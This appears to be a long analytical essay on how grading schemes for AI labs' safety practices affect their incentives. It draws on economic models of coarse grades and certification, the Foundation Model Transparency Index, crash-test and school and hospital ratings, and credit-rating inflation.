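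If all ten labs were alike, a rater could get twice as much work out of them as exact scores would by setting a bar as high as they would tolerate. But Costrell concludes that exact information usually works better once people differ enough, and the labs in FLI's index differ a lot, with the top score eight times the bottom one.

Costrell's model needs adjusting for AI labs because it assumes so many students that raising the standard a little always discourages a few of them and no individual matters. There are only nine labs, so a rater can't fine-tune a standard without appearing to favor particular ones. For example, moving the B- cut-off from 2.7 to 2.6 would change only Anthropic's grade.

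### Whether hiding detail can ever increase effort

In the cut-off model, grades give some labs a stronger reason to improve than exact scores would, but only by giving others a weaker one. In *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard*, Saeedi and Shourideh (2020) looked for conditions under which hiding detail increases overall effort. In their model, a rater sees a noisy measure of a company's work and decides how much of that measure to publish. Buyers then pay the company what they expect its work to be worth, given what they can see.

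Ordinarily, more effort makes high results more likely and low results less likely all along the scale, and companies then make the most effort when the rater publishes every result exactly. If the rater lumps several results into one grade, buyers pay the average for all of them, so a company gains nothing by doing slightly better within the grade. The gain from crossing into the next grade doesn't make up for that loss. Saeedi and Shourideh, unlike Costrell, assume that companies don't differ in ability, so their model has no weaker companies to discourage and no middle group to push.

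Their answer changes if effort makes extreme results more likely in both directions. Suppose a lab can test its model lightly and score 2.0 for certain, or test it thoroughly and score 3.0 half the time, when the results are reassuring, and 1.0 the other half, when the testers find something alarming. With exact scores, both choices average 2.0 and thorough testing takes more effort, so the lab tests lightly. If the rater instead gives every score below 2.5 the same grade, a 1.0 is no worse for the lab than a 2.0, and only thorough testing can earn a higher grade, so thorough testing becomes worthwhile.

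The reverse holds for effort that makes results more consistent, which Saeedi and Shourideh associate with maintenance. The rating that produces the most of this effort shows low results in detail and groups high ones together, because a very high result is mostly luck and a very low one suggests neglect.

Safety work at AI labs probably includes both types. Testing a new model for dangerous abilities can reveal problems because the lab did it well, whereas protecting a model's weights from theft is closer to maintenance. If so, a single overall letter grade can't give the best incentive for both, and a rater might do better with a lenient scale for testing and a strict one for security. No AI safety rater has tried this, and the size of the effect is unknown.

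### When labs care about their rank

We have assumed so far that the lab cares about its own score, but it may care more about ranking above other labs. In *Grading exams*, Dubey and Geanakoplos (2010) modelled students who want mainly to rank above their classmates, and found that they often work harder when graded A, B or C than when given exact marks out of 100.

In a class of two students who care only about rank, the strong one scores 95 with work and 85 without, and the weak one scores 80 with work and 65 without. If the teacher publishes exact marks, the strong student always comes first, so neither has a reason to work. If the teacher publishes only whether each mark is above 90, the strong student has to work to stand out, because an 85 would get the same grade as the weak student's 65. If the cut-off is 75 instead, the weak student can draw level with the strong one by working.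 No single cut-off motivates both students in this example, so the teacher has to decide whose effort matters more.

Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 points, which puts it in something like the strong student's position. If Anthropic cared only about rank, an exact score would give it no reason to do more until OpenAI got closer. On a scale without pluses and minuses, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would all have a C, and Anthropic would need a 3.0 to have the top grade to itself again. FLI's present scale puts Anthropic one step ahead of the other two. The pluses help OpenAI, though, which needs only 0.02 more points to get the same grade as Anthropic.

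Dubey and Geanakoplos also proved that absolute grading motivates students better than curved grading, provided that the students' scores are independent of each other. A curve makes a student's grade depend on other students' luck as well as their own, so the grade reflects their work less closely. But a curve also cancels out luck that affects everyone, such as an unusually hard exam. FLI's scores aren't independent, since the same reviewers grade all the labs, and a harsher panel would lower every score together. The proof therefore doesn't apply directly to AI labs, and tournament theory, which deals with rewards for beating rivals, is more relevant.

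### Why certifiers often publish only a pass

Most safety seals and eco-labels have one level, even when the certifier measured quality in much more detail. One explanation is profit. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, found that a certifier without competitors may profit most by revealing only whether a product meets a minimum standard.

Suppose five sellers have products worth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and buyers can't tell which is which. The certifier passes everything except the worthless product. Passed products sell for their average value, 2.50, and a product without a certificate sells for nothing. So all four sellers who pass will pay a fee of up to 2.50, even the one whose product is worth 1, and the certifier collects 10. If it reported exact values and charged everyone the same fee, it could collect at most 4.50, from a fee of 1.50 that only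 the sellers of the best three products would pay. The certifier earns more from a vague certificate because sellers pay to avoid looking like the worst. Lizzeri also showed that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything.

This result depends heavily on the flat fee. *The irrelevance of fee structures for certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) shows that a certifier who can charge more for a better certificate makes the same profit while revealing everything. After the 2007–2009 financial crisis, some proposed flat upfront fees for credit-rating agencies so that agencies would have less reason to give flattering ratings, but flat fees also give a profit-seeking certifier a reason to be vague.

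None of this describes today's AI raters, who don't charge the labs. It would matter if labs paid for their own safety certificates. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) reached a similar conclusion in *Test Design and Minimum Standards* for sellers who choose which test to take. Simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate such a market, and a regulator could improve the outcome by raising the pass mark.

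*Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2014) explains why a certifier that wants to inform the public rather than make a profit might still give vague grades. Firms have to apply to be graded, and applying takes time and effort. A mediocre firm won't apply if the certifier will publish its exact quality, but it might apply for a "pass" that better firms also get.

In their main example, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a firm's reward is the public's estimate of its quality. If applying costs 0.4 and the certifier publishes exact scores, only firms above 0.8 apply. A firm at 0.8 would net 0.4 by applying, which equals the public's estimate of a firm that doesn't apply. If the certifier publishes only a pass at 0.5, the whole top half applies, because the public estimates 0.75 for a firm that passes and 0.25 for one without a certificate, a gap larger than the cost of applying.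 The average squared error of the public's estimates falls from 0.043 to 0.021.

An "honours" scheme cuts the error further, to 0.011, by giving a plain pass to firms between 0.4 and 0.8 and exact scores to those above. But if applying costs only 0.1, exact scores are far more informative than a pass mark, and honours grading is only slightly better than exact scores.

Harbaugh and Rasmusen therefore expect detailed grades when the certifier doesn't need anyone's permission. They checked this against eco-labels in OECD countries and found that only 5 of 174 voluntary labels gave exact scores or more than a few levels, while all five mandatory ones did.

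The Future of Life Institute (FLI) grades labs whether they agree or not, which fits its use of plus and minus grades and decimals. But it needs their cooperation for its survey, which has 35 questions, 16 of them on whistleblowing, and it publishes the answers in full. A lab with a mediocre whistleblowing policy would spend staff time showing everyone that the policy is mediocre. The four labs that didn't answer in 2026 may have had other reasons. By Harbaugh and Rasmusen's logic, though, FLI might hear from more of them if it offered to report only whether a policy meets a stated minimum, and published full answers for labs that wanted the credit.

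This result is of limited use for judging incentives, because Harbaugh and Rasmusen treat each firm's quality as fixed and study only how much the public learns. A grading scheme that gets more labs to answer a survey could still give them less reason to change their policies.

### What a grade is worth

All of these models assume that the people being graded know the reward. Costrell's students know the graduate wage, and Lizzeri's sellers know the price of a certified product. OpenAI may not know what it would gain from a C+ instead of a C, and no one has measured it.

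This uncertainty could matter more than where the cut-offs are. In the model without luck, a lab's reach was 0.32 points when V was 1. If V were 0.01, reach would be 0.03, and OpenAI would be the only lab in the table with a reason to act. Reach grows with the square root of V, so making grades four times as important to the labs would only double the gap they are willing to close.

V probably isn't the same at every cut-off either. A B- would be the first overall B that FLI has given to any lab, which might earn Anthropic more coverage than an ordinary step. Escaping an F may also be worth a lot, since the summary of the 2026 index singles out the three companies with failing grades. But even if leaving the F band were worth ten ordinary steps, an extra 0.1 points would be worth only about 0.03 of a step to Mistral with an error of 0.1. A large V makes a big jump more attractive but adds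 very little incentive for small improvements far from a cut-off.

The value of a grade also depends on who else has it. In *The Impact of Educational Standards on the Level and Distribution of Earnings*, Betts (1998) argued that raising educational standards can increase the earnings of the least able students as well as the best, though most economists who had studied the question thought only the best students gained. When the bar goes up, some fairly capable people fall below it, and employers think better of those who failed. The same could happen with labs. The three labs that got an F in July 2026 scored 0.48 on average. If FLI had given an F to everything below 1.0, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would have joined them, the average would have been 0.64, and an F would have reflected slightly less badly on Mistral.

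## If every lab fails, does the pressure to improve weaken?

A bad grade may put less pressure on a lab to improve when every other lab has one too. This is nearly the case already, since neither SaferAI nor the Future of Life Institute (FLI) has given any lab a good overall grade.

### Why a shared fail might be comfortable

Suppose a bank runs its customer service on one lab's model and learns that the lab has an F for safety. If rival labs have Bs, the bank has a reason to switch. If they all have Fs, switching would cost money and leave the bank no safer. A researcher choosing between job offers from two labs with Fs has the same problem.

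Each lab also gets less blame when every lab fails. If only one lab in nine fails, people conclude that something is wrong with that lab, but if all nine fail, they see a problem with the industry, and the staff of any one lab can tell themselves that theirs is normal.

The next grade may also look out of reach. In the cut-off model, a lab far below the next grade gains almost nothing from a small improvement, and a standard strict enough to fail everyone probably leaves several labs a long way down. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist on FLI's panel, has a standard of this kind. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, quotes him asking labs to prove that the yearly risk of losing control of their systems is below one in a hundred million, as for nuclear reactors. Russell says labs admit the risk could be one in ten, one in five or even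 one in three. A lab that halved its risk from one in five to one in ten would still be ten million times over his limit. (This is Russell's own view, and FLI's grading sheets don't use the number.)

When every lab gets a poor grade, people start to question the grading. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that Mistral, which came last in July 2026, complained that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights. The American Bazaar reported that xAI answered a press enquiry about its December 2025 grade with "Legacy media lies", apparently an automatic reply. Max Tegmark of FLI told NBC News that the only reason for so many Cs, Ds and Fs was that AI has fewer regulations than sandwich-making. If he is right, no single lab is much to blame for its grade, which is a better excuse than either company gave.

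### Why the pressure might survive

FLI publishes numerical scores as well as letter grades. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all have an F, but customers who read the scores can see that xAI's is about twice Mistral's. Journalists also look past the letters. Axios reported that Meta had climbed from sixth to fourth place and that xAI had dropped from fourth to seventh. Ranks still distinguish labs when every lab fails, but they put less pressure on the leader to improve. Anthropic can stay first with a C+ as long as nobody catches up.

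A lab that starts with a low grade can also improve in public, which a lab with an A cannot do. The European Union left the top class of its energy labels almost empty when it rescaled them in 2021, partly for this reason. FLI prints each lab's previous grade beside the new one, with an arrow showing the direction of change, and its recommendations are meant to show that labs can raise their scores with only modest effort.

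Regulators, unlike customers, don't need ratings to distinguish between labs. If every lab falls below a reasonable minimum, that is evidence that voluntary measures aren't working, which is roughly what FLI concludes. In Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group's latest report card*, Tegmark called for a regulator, like the US Food and Drug Administration, that would make companies prove to experts that their models are safe before selling them.

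Every company scored low in the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), with none above 54 out of 100. Even so, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the first edition contributed to the EU AI Act's disclosure rules for general-purpose models and to a bill in the US Congress.

But the threat of regulation is a weak incentive for any single lab. Suppose a new law would cost each of nine labs $100 million, and one lab's improvement would make the law two percentage points less likely. The improvement would save each lab an expected $2 million, or $18 million in total. If it costs $5 million, no lab would pay for it alone, though all nine would gain by splitting the cost. A lab that favours regulation wouldn't count the $2 million as a saving. Anthropic, for example, endorsed California's SB 53 before it passed.

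Raters usually want their grades both to inform legislators and to help customers compare labs. If every lab fails a strict fixed standard, legislators get a clear message, but customers learn almost nothing about which lab to choose. FLI publishes letter grades for legislators and decimal scores for customers, which seems sensible. But FLI also campaigns for regulation, and in February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar national campaign for AI safety rules. There is no sign that this lowers the grades, which come from outside experts, but a lab could cite it to dismiss a report that fails every lab.

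### The transparency index: a low start, a rise and a fall

The FMTI is the closest thing to a test of these arguments among AI companies, because it gave low marks to a whole field and has since scored that field twice more.

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Source of the evidence | Average | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Original 100 | Researchers' own search | 37 | 54 |
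| May 2024 | 14 | Same 100 | Reports from all 14 companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | New 100 | Reports from seven companies, researchers' search for six | 41 | 95 |

All eight developers that appeared in both of the first two editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index raised their scores, by 19 points on average, under the same rubric and the same standard for awarding a point. In the second edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) found that the 14 companies had each made new information public on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. AI21 Labs gained the most, going from 25 to 75. It was scored on the same model both times, Jurassic-2, so the whole gain came from disclosing more about it.

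Starting at the bottom evidently didn't discourage AI21 Labs. OpenAI, which had been among the leaders in 2023, gained a single point. Progress was probably possible partly because the standard was demanding but within reach. Even in 2023, 82 of the indicators were each met by at least one company, so a company that copied its competitors' best disclosures could have scored 82. SaferAI's standard isn't within reach in this way.

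Some of the rise came from a change in method. In 2023 the researchers searched the internet for evidence and may have missed things, whereas in 2024 the companies made their own case and argued about the scores over several weeks. Some of the new information was also easy to give, as when several companies clarified that they didn't use human labour to create training data. Companies could also choose not to take part, and five of the 19 that the researchers approached didn't submit a report. One of the five was Inflection, which was among the three lowest scorers in 2023 and left instead of improving.

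About half of the fall in the average score from 58 to 41 in 2025 is due to a change in which companies took part. The four new companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22, while the nine that had been scored before averaged about 49. Two of the three best scorers from 2024 were also missing.

Wan and colleagues also replaced the original indicators with a new set that focused more on how companies acquire training data, how people use their models, and how the companies monitor that use. Harder indicators would lower a company's score even if it disclosed as much as before. That may fully explain why Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost two, five and six points. It is a much less plausible explanation for OpenAI's loss of 14, Meta's of 29 or Mistral's of 37, since IBM scored 95 on the same new indicators.

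Some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), Meta released no technical report for its flagship model Llama 4, and Google was so late with the documents for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers complained. Mistral wrote a report for the researchers in 2024 but not in 2025, which may explain part of its fall in score. But Anthropic also stopped writing one and lost only five points.

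Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all placed in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues take this to mean that the biggest companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to seek a high one. If so, failing every company could weaken the pressure to improve, because a company that only wants to stay off the bottom can do badly when its competitors are all doing badly too.

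This reading is a guess based on the pattern of scores, and there are other explanations. A company facing lawsuits over its training data has legal reasons to say little about that data, whatever people think of its score. The three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses, which probably ask more questions than people who use a chatbot at home. This suggests that a company's customers affect its score more than the number of other companies with failing scores does.

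A study of face-recognition software that Bommasani and colleagues cite as a precedent compared previously tested companies with untested ones, which the FMTI does not do. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested systems from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii and found that all three were much less accurate for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested them again, along with systems from Amazon and Kairos. The first three had narrowed the gaps considerably, while Amazon and Kairos had gaps about as large as the first three had in 2017. If the whole field had been improving anyway, Amazon and Kairos should have improved as well. All three companies did badly in 2017 and nobody fined them, but they still improved. It helped that the problem was narrow, easy to explain and embarrassing.

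### A crash test that most cars did badly in

In August 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US nonprofit funded by car insurers, began publishing results from a new crash test. A car travelling at 40 miles an hour hits a rigid barrier with only the outer quarter of its front end, on the driver's side, as if clipping a tree. Most cars did well in the older frontal test, which uses more of the front end, but in the new one the barrier largely missed the structures that absorb the impact.

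The institute has four ratings. Of the first 11 cars it tested, all midsize luxury or near-luxury models, two were "good", one was "acceptable", four were "marginal" and four were "poor". The poor ones included a Mercedes and an Audi. Only two of the first 13 small SUVs, tested in 2013, did better than marginal, as did only one of the first 11 minicars.

Carmakers responded quickly. Mazda modified its CX-5 SUV within months, and the car's rating rose from marginal to good. Toyota's Camry, one of the best-selling cars in the US, was rated poor in December 2012 and acceptable a year later, after Toyota strengthened it without waiting for the next full redesign. Within a few years, good ratings had become common.

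Carmakers that did poorly on the new test lost an award they used in advertising, the Top Safety Pick, which the institute gives to its best performers. From the 2014 model year, a car needed at least an acceptable result in that test to get it. When most competitors are failing, the first company to fix its cars has the award nearly to itself, so widespread failure may even have made improvement more attractive.

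Carmakers also had proof that a car could pass the test. Volvo, which had run a similar test of its own for years, made one of the two cars that did well in the first round. AI labs have no such example in existential safety, where no lab has scored above a D+.

The improvement was narrower than it looked. In 2016 the institute took seven small SUVs with good ratings and crashed them on the passenger's side. Only one would have earned a good rating there. Some manufacturers had strengthened only the side that the institute tested. The institute began rating the passenger's side in 2017. A lab could do the same as those manufacturers by improving only what appears in a rater's evidence sheets.

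AI labs also differ from carmakers in how they can improve their results and what they would gain by doing so. A single part of a car's structure decides much of its crash rating, so an engineer knows roughly what to change, and millions of buyers compare cars before choosing one. No single part of FLI's assessment has that much influence on a lab's overall grade, and no award depends on the grade.

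### When only some fail

Most of the evidence that bad grades lead to improvement comes from public services in which a minority failed. If failing is easier to accept when everyone else fails too, grades should work best in services like these.

Florida has graded its public schools from A to F since 1999. In 2002 the state changed its formula at short notice, and some schools got an F they wouldn't have got under the old rules. *Feeling the Florida Heat?* (Rouse, Hannaway and colleagues, 2013) used this change to compare otherwise similar schools. Test scores in the F schools rose by very roughly a tenth of a standard deviation, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 54th. The F schools also changed how they worked, for example by spending more time on instruction and giving more attention to pupils who were behind, and these changes accounted for a meaningful part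 of the gain.

New York City offers a faster test. It first gave its schools letter grades in November 2007, and about one school in eight got a D or an F. *Short-Run Impacts of Accountability on School Quality* (Rockoff and Turner, 2010) compared schools whose underlying scores fell just above and just below a cut-off. Those that had just missed the better grade did better in English and maths tests the following January and March, with the larger gain in maths. The schools on either side of the line were nearly identical, so the letter itself must have made the difference.

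Failing had serious consequences in both places. In Florida, two Fs in four years entitled pupils to a voucher for a private school or a place at a better public one, and the state sent failing schools inspectors and extra help. In New York, a principal could lose their job and the city could close the school. Neither study can separate the effect of public embarrassment from that of these threats.

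A comparison between England and Wales comes closer. From 2001 to 2005 the English government gave every hospital trust between zero and three stars each year, based largely on waiting times. Twelve trusts got no stars in the first round, the newspapers called them the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. Wales had waiting-time targets too, but its government didn't publish rankings or dismiss managers over them.

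Waiting times fell much faster in England than in Wales. By 2003 hardly anyone in England was waiting more than a year for a planned operation, while such waits were still common in Wales, which spent more on health per person. Bevan and Wilson (2013), in *Does 'naming and shaming' work for schools and hospitals?*, attribute the difference to the public ranking. They saw a similar pattern in education, where Welsh secondary schools fell behind English ones after Wales stopped publishing school league tables in 2001.

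From 1996, English ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, and many missed it for years. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) found that performance jumped once the target counted towards their star ratings. Services in Wales and Scotland, which had similar targets but no star ratings, didn't improve in the same way. Some of the English improvement was false, because a few services appear to have altered their recorded times to come in just under eight minutes.

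The Welsh comparison shows that a target with neither publication nor a threat behind it achieved little. It doesn't show that publication works without a threat, because managers in England who got no stars could lose their jobs.

Together with the crash test and the face-recognition audits, these cases suggest that the number of failures matters less than what happens to those who fail. Carmakers and face-recognition companies improved although most or all of them had done badly. English hospitals improved when only a minority had done badly, but jobs were at stake. AI labs are now roughly in a situation where every lab fails and none faces consequences, and none of these cases shows a group in that situation going on to make expensive changes.

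### What the labs did after their low grades

FLI argues that its index is already changing what labs do. Tegmark told Axios in July 2026 that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and said that more than half the companies now answer it, up from little or no interest at first. He may be right about the discussions, but outsiders can't see them and he isn't neutral. The number of labs answering stayed at five between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, as Meta joined and xAI left.

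In both of those editions, the five labs that answered the survey took the top five places. This may be because the survey gives reviewers evidence they would otherwise lack, or because labs that care about safety are more willing to talk about it. Labs with poor grades may also give up on the exercise. Z.ai is a reason to doubt the simplest explanation, since it answered both times and its score still fell from 1.12 to 0.88.

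Meta looks like the best evidence that the index works. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised it to complete the survey, and by the next edition Meta had done so and risen from a D to a D+, with better grades in four of the six domains. But completing the survey can explain only part of the rise. It is one of ten indicators in the information sharing domain, and the gain in that domain accounts for between 0.05 and 0.17 of Meta's overall rise of 0.22.

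Meta had other reasons to change as well. Reviewers linked its new attitude to a change in leadership, and it had published a fuller safety framework as legal deadlines approached in the US and Europe. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk. Meta told FLI that it was developing a reporting system for staff, and described the dangers it would cover in almost the same words. Meta was very likely responding more to the law than to its D grade.

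**xAI**, by contrast, fell from fourth place and a D to an F, and it stopped answering the survey. Discouragement might explain this, although fourth place and a score only 0.13 below the next grade weren't especially discouraging. A more obvious cause is that SpaceX bought the company in February 2026, two months before FLI sent out the survey.

Silence probably didn't cause most of xAI's fall either. When FLI assessed whistleblowing policies in 2026, it used xAI's answers from the previous year and still scored the company's policy 1.0 out of 10. Reviewers also criticised gaps in xAI's risk testing and said there was no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

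Whistleblowing policies have improved since the Future of Life Institute (FLI) began grading them. In July 2025, FLI found that only OpenAI had made its full policy public. By December, Anthropic had promised to publish its policy and Google DeepMind had described its own in FLI's survey. Anthropic's policy was public by February 2026, but Google DeepMind's still isn't. These changes came soon after FLI asked for them.

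However, others were also asking AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. A coalition of whistleblower groups began a campaign for this in July 2025. The EU's code of practice for AI developers, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, lists publication as one sign of a healthy attitude to risk. SB 53 then made some of the underlying protections compulsory. After a public row over clauses that stopped former staff from criticising the company, OpenAI had published its policy in October 2024, before FLI released its first grades.

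The index may still have helped the campaign, whose organisers cited FLI's findings to show how few companies had published anything. That would fit Kogen's study of the 2018 Ranking Digital Rights index, which rated 26 technology and telecoms companies on privacy and free expression. Kogen interviewed people at 11 of the companies and 14 campaign groups and, according to Bommasani and colleagues, concluded that the index had clear influence and was a useful tool for social movements. If FLI's index works the same way, failing every company does it little harm, because campaigners can still use the results.

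The rival cause is easiest to see in safety frameworks. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, before FLI had graded anyone, Meta and xAI both promised to publish a framework by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. Both published their first frameworks that month, two months after they got low grades in the first edition of FLI's index, so the timing overstates the index's influence.

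Seven of the nine labs signed the Seoul commitments, and all of those except Z.ai and Mistral have published a framework. Neither of the two labs that didn't sign, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, has published one. So a public promise wasn't always enough, but no lab has produced a framework in response to a low grade alone. DeepSeek has now had three low grades in this domain, and Z.ai has had four.

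FLI's advice to individual labs gives a more detailed record. The table compares some of its December 2025 recommendations with what FLI found in evidence gathered up to June 2026.

| Lab | Advice in December 2025 | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Answer the survey | Done |
| Meta | Sign the EU code of practice | Still declines |
| Anthropic | Replace vague danger thresholds with measurable ones | Same advice again |
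| OpenAI | Make danger thresholds measurable | Same advice again |
| OpenAI | Lobby less against state AI laws | Reviewers criticised its shifting position on an Illinois law and its ties to a political fund |
| Google DeepMind | Make danger thresholds measurable and clarify who acts on them | Same advice again |
| xAI | Say who is responsible for acting on risks | Reviewers still found no defined decision-maker |
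| Z.ai | Publish a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy | Neither published |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek | Publish a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy, and answer the survey | None of the three |

Six months isn't long to write a safety framework, and Google DeepMind and Meta did revise theirs during that time. Still, the one request in the table that a lab clearly met was the easiest, filling in a survey. That takes some staff time, while a measurable threshold could one day require a company to hold back a product.

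Labs moved in the opposite direction on the most demanding commitment, the pledge to pause development unilaterally. Four labs weakened or dropped it, several of them citing competition, and FLI's reviewers warned of a race to the bottom. The argument about shared failure would predict this, since a lab that drops a pledge hardly stands out when its main rivals have done the same. But competition would produce the same result if nobody graded the labs. Grades could have prevented it only if a better grade were worth more to a lab than the lead it would lose by pausing, and no one has shown that any grade is worth that much.

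## Why do ratings inflate, and what follows when they do?

AI lab safety grades could still inflate, even though no lab has a high grade yet. Credit-rating agencies also had a strict reputation before they inflated their ratings. *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (Levin, 2010) quotes a journalist who wrote in 1995 that company treasurers would probably rank the agencies somewhere between a trip to the dentist and a tax audit. About ten years later, the agencies gave their top rating to securities built on risky mortgages, then cut most of them to junk. Levin chaired the Senate subcommittee that investigated why.

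A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, on a scale that runs from AAA down to C or D. Anything below BBB- is "junk", which many pension funds and insurers are not allowed to hold. Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, have more than 90% of the market. Investors used to pay for ratings, but in the early 1970s, around the time cheap photocopying made ratings easy to share, the agencies began charging the borrowers instead.

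### Fees that depend on good news

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models what happens when a company pays for its own rating. The company wants to sell a security that is equally likely to be good or bad. An agency posts its fee, studies the security and proposes a rating, and the company then decides whether to buy the rating and publish it. A bad rating only lowers the price investors will pay, so the company never buys one. The agency therefore earns its fee only if it proposes a good rating.

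Fear for its reputation is what holds the agency back. Investors can't tell at first whether a rating is honest, but if the agency praised a security it believed to be bad and that security defaults, they find out and ignore the agency from then on. The agency inflates when

fee > e × p × R

where e is the chance that its private assessment is right, p is the chance that a bad security defaults, and R is the future profit it would lose if investors caught it.

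Suppose the agency is right 90% of the time, a bad security has a 10% chance of defaulting, and the agency has $20 million of future profit at stake. The expected cost of inflating is $1.8 million, so a $1 million fee isn't enough to make inflating worthwhile. In a boom, struggling borrowers can refinance, and the chance of default might drop to 5%. The expected cost is then $0.9 million, which is less than the fee, so the agency rates every security good.

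Booms also increase what an agency can gain by inflating ratings. Bolton and colleagues expect more investors to take ratings at face value in good times, so a good rating is worth more and the agency can charge more for it. Large repeat customers have a similar effect. In a sample of securities built on subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit records), 12 banks accounted for 80% of the deals.

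### Shopping among honest raters

Published ratings can be too high even if every agency is honest. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed this in a 2009 model in which companies collect several opinions and publish the one they like best. The table gives the chance that a bad security gets at least one "good" rating, assuming the agencies' mistakes are independent.

| Each agency is right | One opinion | Best of two | Best of three |
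|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 5% | 10% | 14% |
| 80% of the time | 20% | 36% | 49% |

The upward bias comes entirely from the company's choice of what to publish, and it grows as the agencies' opinions become less reliable. Skreta and Veldkamp therefore expected more inflation for complicated securities, because honest agencies disagree more about them. Investors could correct for the bias if they knew how many opinions the company had requested, but they usually don't know.

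In Bolton and colleagues' model, two rating agencies can serve investors worse than one because companies can shop for ratings. A second opinion adds information, but it also gives the company another chance to get the rating it wants.

In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, got the three big agencies to agree to charge upfront, regardless of the rating they proposed. In Bolton and colleagues' model, this removes the agency's reason to inflate, but a company can still pay for a bad rating and keep it unpublished. They would therefore also make agencies disclose every rating a company requests. They warn that an agency with a guaranteed fee may put less work into its analysis, so somebody would need to check its methods.

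### What happened when Fitch grew

Fitch's expansion, which began in the 1990s, created a natural experiment on competition between raters. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that Fitch's share in real estate rose from 17% to 42% between the first and second halves of their 1995–2006 sample, but only from 12% to 15% in air, water and truck transport. If competition inflates ratings, the ratings from S&P and Moody's should have risen most, relative to the general trend, in the industries where Fitch gained most.

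Becker and Milbourn found that a rise of 14 percentage points in Fitch's market share (one standard deviation) was associated with a rating one notch higher, such as A instead of A-, for about one firm in five. The effect shrank to about one firm in nine when they compared each firm only with itself over time and controlled for its finances. It was larger for companies with a lot of debt, which gain most from a good rating.

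The ratings also became less useful. The link between a bond's rating and its interest rate was a third weaker in industries where Fitch had a large share (the 75th percentile) than in those where it had a small share (the 25th). In one analysis, firms with junk ratings from S&P were 7.7 times as likely as other firms to default within three years when Fitch's share was small, but 2.2 times as likely when it was large.

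Ratings shopping can't explain this, because Moody's and S&P rate nearly all US corporate bonds whether or not the company pays. Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the future profits that a good reputation protects, which means a smaller R in the inequality above.

Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that were changing in other ways, which could explain the pattern Becker and Milbourn found. They checked, and Fitch's share didn't follow industry profits or borrowing. Company accounts also predicted defaults just as well where Fitch was large, so those firms weren't simply harder to judge. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, used the same measure of competition and found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings after controlling for unobservable differences between industries. Competition isn't always harmful. Becker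 and Milbourn cite a study of insurers in which ratings improved after S&P entered a market that had only one rater.

### The AAA mortgage securities

Banks that sold mortgage securities could shop for favorable ratings much more easily than companies that issue ordinary bonds can. A bank would pool thousands of home loans and sell claims on the repayments in layers, or tranches. The top tranche received its money first, so it could earn a AAA rating even if the loans were subprime. Agencies couldn't rate these deals from public accounts, so a bank could block an unwelcome rating by withholding information.

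Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities between 2000 and 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. The three agencies' combined revenue doubled between 2002 and 2007, mostly because of complex products like these. In an email that Levin's subcommittee found, an S&P analyst complained that a new model was months late because staff had to "massage" the subprime numbers "to preserve market share".

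Several studies found that rating standards slipped. *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, 2010) compared mortgage-backed deals with similar risks and found that ratings became steadily more generous between early 2005 and mid-2007, although riskier deals still had a smaller share of highly rated securities. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) examined 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are repackaged pools of such securities. It found that one of the top agencies had often made the AAA portion larger than its main model supported, and that the deals with the biggest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades.

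Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that tranches rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P were more likely to default than tranches rated AAA by only one of them. If shopping alone explained the inflated ratings, the tranches with two ratings should have been safer, since the bank had no bad opinion to hide. The finding fits the paper's alternative explanation, catering, in which agencies loosen their judgments to keep up with a competitor.

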